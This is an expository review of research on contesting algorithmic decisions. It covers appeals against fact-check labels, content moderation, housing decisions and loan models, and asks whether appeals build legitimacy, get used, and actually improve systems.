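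Lurie wrote in the workshop paper that publishers had no easy or meaningful way to appeal, and the 2020 study adds to that account. Publishers did have two channels. The panel had a feedback link, though Google would not tell the technology site Gizmodo who read the feedback. On its help page, Google also advised publishers to contact the fact-checker who had written the review. When the Daily Caller's reporters asked the Post, a spokeswoman replied that its fact-check had never mentioned the Daily Caller and that she couldn't explain the listing. The Post could have changed its verdict, but the dispute was over the match between the fact-check and the Daily Caller, which the Post did not control.

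This was probably a common problem. Lurie and Mustafaraj found the feature on the results pages of 59 publishers, with 221 fact-checks listed in all. In 128 of those listings, the fact-check neither named nor linked to the publisher.

The complaints also did not reflect who was affected. Of the 59 publishers, 31 were on the right, 14 were on the left, and 14 published conspiracy theories, pseudoscience or fake news. Lurie and Mustafaraj collected 45 articles about the feature. Eighteen came from publishers that had it, and almost none of those were on the left. They found no evidence that Google was trying to target conservatives.

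The publishers got their way through publicity, as the engineer with the mislabelled photograph had, but on a larger scale. Google had built the feature for people searching for news, who had no part in the dispute, and Lurie and Mustafaraj say it is unclear whether removing it helped these readers. A publisher knows its own articles and has reason to object to any unflattering match, even a fair one, while a reader who would have benefited from a correct match may never learn that it was removed.

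Lurie therefore doubted that the Berkeley researchers' expert-centred approach would carry over unchanged. Fact-checkers are experts, but they usually stop working on an article once they publish it. The matches continue to affect publishers and readers, and Lurie suggested that such a system should perhaps be accountable mainly to its readers. One possible model for appeals in the paper is a Google experiment that let people report errors in particular parts of an information panel, but this is a version of the flag button and has the same weaknesses. Lurie also asked whether a stronger appeals process might lower people's trust in fact-checkers' verdicts, a possibility the organisers had left out when they expressed their hopes for legitimacy.

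### Borrowing from administrative law

Lyons and colleagues began with the person affected by a decision. They turned to administrative law because official decisions, like algorithmic ones, tend to be made out of public view, and because Australia had spent about 40 years refining ways to contest them. This led them to the questions about notice, standing, hearings and remedies described in the previous section.

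Lyons and colleagues said their paper raised more questions than it answered, and that some features of a system built to restrain human officials might not suit software. An official can state the facts she found and her reasons for a decision, but it is hard to get the same statement from a model whose workings nobody can follow. They thought counterfactual explanations, such as telling a loan applicant that she would have got the loan with €3,000 less debt, might partly make up for this, since nobody has to examine the model's workings to produce them. Such an explanation helps the applicant contest the refusal if it leads her to notice that the bank has counted a debt she no longer owes. If her file is wrong in some other way, she may learn only how to satisfy a mistaken model.

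The analogy is also weaker for private companies. In Australia a review usually starts inside the agency that made the decision, and a person who is still dissatisfied may be able to go to a court or to a tribunal whose power comes from legislation. A bank or a social media company can copy the internal stage, but it can't create an independent body with authority over its own decisions, and it has little reason to want one. If designers borrow only the parts of administrative law that can be built into an interface, they may leave out external review, which makes officials take the internal review seriously.

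### One word for two jobs

When Lyons and colleagues separated designing for contestability, which serves expert users, from designing for contestation, which serves decision subjects, they were describing two quite different projects. Applied to the loan, the differences are these:

| | Designing for contestability | Designing for contestation |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The loan officer | The refused applicant |
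| What she needs to know | How the model weighs each record, how certain it is and where it tends to fail | That a model assessed her, what the bank has on file and why it refused her |
| What she uses | Controls in the software she works with every day | A letter, a form, a telephone line or a hearing |
| What she must be able to do | Correct an entry, depart from the estimate or change a setting | Make someone reconsider and answer her, and go to someone else if they won't |
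| What success looks like | The bank makes better decisions | People whom the bank wrongly refused get the refusal reversed |

The bank that wrongly refuses 100 people could reduce its mistakes without letting anyone appeal them, or offer appeals without improving its initial decisions. If better tools help its officers avoid 40 of those mistakes but it offers no appeals, 60 people are wrongly refused and have no recourse. If it leaves the tools alone and opens an appeals office, all 100 have a chance to be heard, but if 60 appeal and half of them succeed, 70 remain wrongly refused. Someone who values contestability because it makes decisions more accurate should prefer the tools. Someone who thinks people are owed an answer when a machine misjudges them should prefer the appeals office, even though more errors remain.

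The bank's own interests favour improving its officers' software over offering appeals. It profits from better lending decisions, while appeals cost money and give outsiders some power over it. The obstacles that the workshop's organisers named are also harder to overcome for appeals. A software company can have a law firm sign a confidentiality agreement before showing it how a model works, but it can hardly do so with every defendant or loan applicant. People who stand to gain from a different score also have the strongest motive to game it. If "contestability" can mean either project, an organisation will tend to build the one that serves its own staff and call that contestability.

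The workshop text itself moves between the two projects. Vaccaro and colleagues first question whether decision subjects can see algorithmic systems as legitimate. When they turn to what designers should do, they write about making decisions meaningful to "users" and letting people influence how a system performs. Contestability was a broad term, which suited an event meant to attract designers, lawyers and social scientists, and the two projects share some foundations, such as a record of where each piece of data came from. But the broad term also made it easy to defend one project with arguments for the other. The Houston case, for example, shows that teachers needed a way to challenge their scores, which isn't evidence that a lawyer needs sliders.

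### How later authors read the founding texts

Lyons and colleagues had cited the 2017 psychotherapy paper as an example of design for expert users. Two years later, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) amended that reading in *Conceptualising Contestability*, noting that the tool's user is an expert "but also a decision subject". The therapist could explore the software as a professional and dispute its assessment as the person being assessed, so the paper that started the discussion fits both of their categories. This may help explain why both projects came to be called contestability. In the original case one person needed both, and designers didn't have to separate them until they turned to lawyers, who were not being scored, and loan applicants, who had no access to the software's interface.

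By 2021 the three were also using "contestability" for what they had called "contestation" in Austin. They defined it as the ability to contest algorithmic decisions, and held that it requires ways for decision subjects to do so and processes for reviewing the decisions they contest.

Policymakers were already using the word this way before the workshop. In April 2019 the Australian government opened a consultation on eight voluntary principles for AI, one of them called "Contestability". Under this principle, people affected by an algorithm must have "an efficient process" for challenging its use or output. Lyons and colleagues knew of no earlier framework of this kind that made contestability a core principle. They analysed the 65 published submissions that touched on contestability. Respondents disagreed about what it is, but they generally saw it as a protection for individuals and expected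 it to involve the same processes as a challenge to a human decision. Most submissions came from universities and companies, so they provide little evidence of what the people most exposed to such decisions want.

A number of submissions called for a human to review contested decisions. An article from the University of Melbourne, where the three worked, points out that this could be far too much work for a human team. It also suggests there is value in considering contestability from a system's conception, as Almada had proposed. On this view, the two approaches depend on each other, because an organisation that catches errors early has fewer appeals to hear and enough time to hear them properly.

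*From Stem to Stern*, the proposal for a successor workshop in 2024, describes HCI and CSCW work as aimed at making AI contestable to developers and end users. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues wrote that little was known about how to put contestability into practice based on what decision subjects need and prefer. They investigated what information and procedures people would want if an algorithm were used to detect illegal holiday rentals. Lyons and colleagues had proposed much the same kind of research six years earlier, at the end of their workshop paper.

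## Have the founding claims held up?

By the time Yurrita and colleagues did that research, contestability had spread well beyond its founders. In 2022 Kars Alfrink and colleagues published "Contestable AI by Design", which set out a framework of five features, along with six practices for developers. In 2024 the CSCW workshop *From Stem to Stern* extended the idea along AI value chains, the series of organisations that supply data, build a model and put it to use. Under that approach, a loan applicant might challenge the supplier of a false record as well as the bank.

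The papers of 2017 to 2019 made or relied on claims that later studies could test. Such tests matter because an idea can spread among researchers without working. The researchers hoped that contestable design would build legitimacy. Their approach depended on people using the chance to challenge a system, and they expected the system to improve as a result.

### Does a chance to appeal make a system seem fair?

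The organisers of the 2019 workshop had some grounds for their hopes about legitimacy. Psychologists who study procedural justice ask how fair people find the way an organisation makes decisions. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) reports their finding that people consider a process fairer if it gives them a legitimate way to contest the result. That perception can affect whether people accept the decision and how they feel about whoever made it. People also consider an appeal less fair if the original decision-maker hears it.

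Two of the organisers soon tested the idea in social media moderation. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment in which participants faced an unfavourable decision by a platform's moderation system. Some had no way to appeal, and others had one of several kinds of appeal. The researchers measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy participants found the system, and how much control they felt they had. They were surprised to find that none of the appeals improved these perceptions compared with having no way to appeal.

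*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason for caution about this result. The cases were hypothetical, and nothing participants wrote could change the unfavourable outcome. On a real platform, some people would win their appeals and might think better of the system. Still, the reactions of people who lose are a reasonable test of legitimacy, since winners have little reason to reject a decision.

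What participants wrote helps explain the result. They defended their behaviour and added context, which is what appeal forms are designed for. They also questioned the purpose of moderating content and the idea of automating it, and objected to the inconsistency of the whole system. A second ruling on someone's post doesn't address her objection that software shouldn't judge posts at all.

Other experiments have had more encouraging results. In Yurrita Semperena's experiment, people thought a decision process was fairer when they had a way to appeal. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues studied an algorithm that divided goods among the members of a group, and *Fair and Responsible AI* reports that people found the outcome fairer when they could correct or appeal it. Lee's participants had real influence over the result, which may be why they reacted differently from those in the 2020 experiment.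 But they were also cooperating with one another, whereas a social media user is arguing with a company, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a process works. In a doctoral dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems*, Vaccaro (2020) also studied the settings that let people adjust what they see on social media. The settings made users more satisfied whether or not they worked. A bank that judged its appeals process only by a customer survey might therefore get good results from a process that never changed a decision.

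### What users designed for themselves

In June 2020, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues held nine online workshops to find out what users would want instead (*Contestability For Content Moderation*, 2021). The 33 participants belonged to groups that moderation had often harmed: people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists. About two-thirds had experienced moderation themselves or heard about it from a friend.

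Each workshop started with a true story. In one, a stranger shouted a racist insult at a woman's two young sons. She repeated his words in a Facebook post, which the company deleted within 20 minutes. Participants graded the platform on values of their own choosing, then considered four kinds of appeal: the existing button for requesting a review, a structured form, a community forum, and a professional agent who would argue for the user. Finally, they designed their own, beginning with a "magical mug" that could help the person in the story in any way they liked.

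Their designs did much more than improve the form. Some participants wanted juries of randomly chosen users, or elected boards, to set standards and settle disputes. Others wanted help putting together an argument and a human moderator to hear it. One designed a mug from which users' worries would evaporate and then fill the mugs at Instagram's next board meeting, so the directors would have to discuss them. Another participant liked this idea because, in their view, moderators only follow the guidelines. The most common theme was a wish for compassion from the platforms.

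Participants also found problems with their own ideas. A majority vote could go against the minority that moderation had wronged, and the people most eager to serve on a board might hold the most extreme views. Hiring enough human moderators to talk to everyone would be expensive. One participant expected a company with 100 million other users to ignore the complaints of a few.

The workshops were small, and the stories probably influenced which values people named. The workshops also produced only sketches, so they can't show that a jury or an elected board would make moderation more legitimate. But they suggest why the appeals in the 2020 experiment didn't impress anyone. Many workshop participants wanted a say in the rules or access to the people who make them, which an appeal about one post doesn't provide.

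Bad experiences with real appeals may even reduce legitimacy. Carolina Are interviewed people who had lost Instagram and TikTok accounts and found that transgender users and sex workers faced particular barriers to recovering theirs. They experienced the appeals system as opaque and unfair. People who have lost an account are likely to judge appeals more harshly than most, but they are also the people appeals are meant to serve.

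*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that the provider should not decide which appeals a reviewer may hear, that reviewers should have guaranteed access to the record, and that people should be able to see how appeals lead to remedies and new policies. Without these conditions, it argues, people learn from appeals that "process" is a performance. None of the experiments above tested all these conditions together, but the 2020 participants' appeals met few of them, and their reactions largely fit the argument.

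### Do people use the chance to challenge?

Early findings gave reasons to doubt the founding claims. Novice counsellors tended to accept their CORE-MI scores, and many social media users whose posts were removed never appealed. Later researchers looked more closely at what leads people to contest a result.

In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied how people dispute decisions about land and housing. They spoke to 29 people near Chennai, in southern India, and 15 in the Boston area, including applicants, officials and lawyers. Neither setting used algorithms. The researchers chose these settings because governments and development agencies were working on algorithms for similar decisions, and they wanted to understand the existing inequalities first.

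The Indian applicants were Irula, members of an Indigenous community, who needed a free land deed called a patta before they could build a home. Officials sometimes asked for bribes, denied receiving an application or forgot about it. Coordinators from a local non-governmental organisation (NGO), who were Irula themselves, kept dated copies of applications and asked officials to sign them at each follow-up meeting. If an official still didn't respond, the coordinators could file a formal request for information to find out where the application was.

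The coordinators also went with applicants to meetings, because some women felt they couldn't speak "well or courageously" to officials. Applicants also worried about retaliation. Residents of one village said a council leader had pushed them down the housing list because they hadn't supported him in an election. They were still willing to contest decisions, especially as a group.

In the Boston area, some people did not want to appeal. A housing authority refused priority status to a woman who had immigrated from El Salvador. With a case manager's help, she appealed and won. She still didn't understand why the authority had refused her, and said she wouldn't appeal again because she was grateful to be in the country and didn't want to bother anybody.

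The woman's case complicates the usual account, in which a person receives an explanation, understands it and then contests the decision. Here, the case manager understood the explanation on her behalf. A clearer letter might have helped the case manager, but it would not have made the woman more willing to object.

Lawyers also helped by turning a client's story into an argument that the authority would recognise. A tenant about to lose her housing might apologise and promise that it won't happen again. One lawyer said he would instead explain that his client was in treatment for anxiety and depression, and that her doctor would reassess her and consider changing her medication. This addresses the authority's concern about the future, but a tenant filling in an empty box on an online form by herself wouldn't know to include it.

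Karusala and colleagues call this kind of support accompaniment, a term from community health for staying with someone until that person considers the task finished. The researchers may have met unusually many people who had such support, since the NGO arranged their access to the Irula villages and they began their Boston recruitment with lawyers and case managers. The study therefore can't show how many people manage without help, but it describes in detail how much work an appeal can require beyond filing it.

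### A letter about a holiday rental

People with more resources also want help. The Delft researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors, 13 of whom had a background in computing, engineering or law. Each read an invented letter from their city saying that the housing department had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental. The letter disclosed that the department used AI, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by telephone.

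The case came from a model that Amsterdam had planned to help officials decide which reports of illegal rentals to investigate, but had not put into use by January 2024. Participants saw an information sheet about the system, with an invented example of how it had assessed their home. In the example, for instance, the street code added 3.87 to the risk, and the report being anonymous added 2.5.

All 21 participants most wanted to know why the system had flagged them, which these numbers didn't explain. "Don't give me these numbers," one said, asking instead which rule they had broken. An owner with a licence could settle the matter by producing it, but one who had never rented the place out would have to prove that no rental had taken place. Some participants began to question the algorithm itself, but only in that second situation.

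Technical knowledge affected what participants thought they could dispute. Those who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the model worked, because they didn't see how they would use the information. Those who knew more were often curious about the data but unsure what to do with it. Only participants with experience of fairness in AI were ready to challenge how the developers had built the model. Publishing technical details may therefore help a few experts challenge a system but leave most people no better off, unless the experts act on their behalf.

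Many participants wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, and some thought that people who had received the same letter should compare cases and act together. Participants also resented having to correct the AI's mistakes, which they said was not their responsibility. A few wanted compensation for their time if the city was wrong, and one thought that city employees should contest the AI before sending anyone a letter.

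The participants described what they would want, and people who receive a real letter may behave differently. But they had a property to rent out, and most had professional training. If even they expected to need help, poverty or a hostile bureaucracy alone can't explain the Irula applicants' reliance on coordinators.

### Does effort filter out weak complaints?

If appealing takes work, the people who give up may be those with the weakest cases. Atreja and colleagues tested this on Reddit, where volunteer moderators can ban people from a discussion forum and must let them appeal. For four months, in a forum with more than 29 million members, the researchers randomly assigned one of two procedures to each banned user who appealed. Some users messaged the moderators, as is usual on Reddit. Others also had to complete a form with questions about their behaviour and the forum's rules before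 moderators saw their appeal.

About 70 percent of the users who got the form abandoned their appeals, yet moderators granted roughly the same number of appeals from users who got the form as from those who didn't. As a hypothetical example, if moderators normally read 100 appeals and granted six, with the form they would read 30 and still grant about six. The form also stopped 91 percent of abusively worded appeals from reaching moderators.

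This supports an assumption behind the earlier example of the bank with 1,000 refusals, that people with good cases are more likely to pursue them. However, the moderators decided which cases were good, and they looked for signs that a user had reflected on her behaviour and understood the community's norms. A user who thinks she did nothing wrong may have trouble satisfying the moderators, even if she is right. Copying the form in a housing office would also be risky, because a frightened applicant with an excellent case might be among the first to give up.

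### Getting hold of evidence

People who persist in contesting a decision still need evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) compiled 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people contested algorithmic decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and credit. It counted a case as successful if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a court ruling for the people who brought it, or a regulator's finding against the organisation.

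| Access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Of the cases that had ended, 93 percent succeeded when people had some access to evidence, compared with 9 percent when they had none. The six cases that failed despite full access were all against online platforms, which a US law known as Section 230 protects from many claims regardless of the evidence.

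The gap between 93 and 9 percent almost certainly overstates how much access would help other people. Stewart attributes much of it to selection, since weak cases seldom reach a court. Stewart's classification of borderline cases could widen it further. People who could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and so had a better chance of winning with or without access, counted as having partial access. Those who could only call the system biased counted as having none.

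Stewart proposes a right to test a system by changing the inputs and seeing whether the result changes, without access to the model's workings. The loan applicant could remove the old debt from her file and see whether the bank would then have accepted her. This would give her evidence before she had a lawyer. It would also show a dishonest applicant which details were worth faking, which is the gaming problem the 2019 organisers had identified. In high-risk areas, Stewart would give access through licensed representatives.

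Some people already run such tests without a right to do so. One of the lawyers Karusala and colleagues interviewed was building a case against an algorithm that landlords used to screen tenants. The investigation included testing which kinds of application the algorithm accepted and rejected. The lawyer still depended on housing organisations to find and support people it had turned down.

### Do challenges make the system better?

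Hirsch's team wanted software to record disagreements so that its operators could find patterns in them, and the Berkeley researchers expected designers to learn from challenges. To confirm this, someone would need to show that disagreements recorded in a working system led to a change in its model, and that the new model made fewer mistakes.

The claim that recorded disagreements improve systems that judge people still rests more on a plausible argument than on a demonstrated example. The main studies of CORE-MI, lawyers' document-review software, automated fact-checking and social media appeals don't document such an improvement, though one may well have happened, since a company needn't publish its reasons for retraining a model.

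The technical part of the founding claims is not in doubt, since users of interactive machine learning have corrected classifiers and seen them improve. But those users were training classifiers for their own use, and an organisation has more reason to doubt corrections from people its system has assessed.

Facebook's real-name policy shows how an appeal can succeed without changing the system. Vaccaro and colleagues recount that the company's software systematically suspended Native American users with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes. Many appealed. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but the software kept suspending other people in the same way. He told his story to the *Washington Post*, and Facebook eventually changed its process after the community went to the press.

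A similar gap between exceptions and rules appeared in the housing study. Near Chennai, a woman whose husband had disappeared couldn't get a widow's benefits card because she had no death certificate. After officials repeatedly refused her and others like her, the women went to the district office as a group, attracted press coverage and got their cards immediately. It was unclear whether officials would make the same exception for the next woman in that position. In the Boston area, legal advocates did change a rule, reducing how far back housing authorities look into applicants' criminal records, but they did it by taking part in public consultations on policy rather than by winning an appeal.

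One of the Delft participants proposed a remedy with the same weakness. If the city flagged someone by mistake, the reviewer would stop the system from flagging that person again. The owner would not get a second letter, but the model would be just as likely to be wrong about other houses.

People who want the wider system to change often use channels outside it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) examines disputes over AI in which people appealed to organisations or regulators, protested or went to court. These disputes often began with a harmful output. People then challenged the system's design or how an organisation had bought and supervised it, and a better model would not settle a dispute about whether the organisation should have bought one.

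Companies may learn little from user feedback even when they collect a great deal of it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) examines products that generate text, images and other content, many of which rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These can produce many shallow responses, since a thumbs-down doesn't show whether an answer was false, offensive or merely too long. When products asked for more detail, their feedback tools were often hard to use and didn't organise the answers in a way that would clearly help improve the product.

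*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting changes to the rules. Outsiders could then see whether challenges lead to changes, which they can't tell from legal victories alone. Stewart's 102 successful cases, for instance, include settlements that may have left the algorithm unchanged.

A register would still not show that the changes were improvements. Take an invented case in which a tenth of a bank's applicants complain about its decisions. The model is wrong about 40 percent of them and about 10 percent of everyone else, so its overall error rate is

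0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 percent.

The bank retrains the model on the complaints. The error rate falls to 10 percent among applicants like those who complained but rises to 15 percent among the rest:

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5 percent.

Complaints would drop and the register would list a change of policy, even though the model had become less accurate. The bank would have to check a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody had contested, to detect the loss of accuracy.
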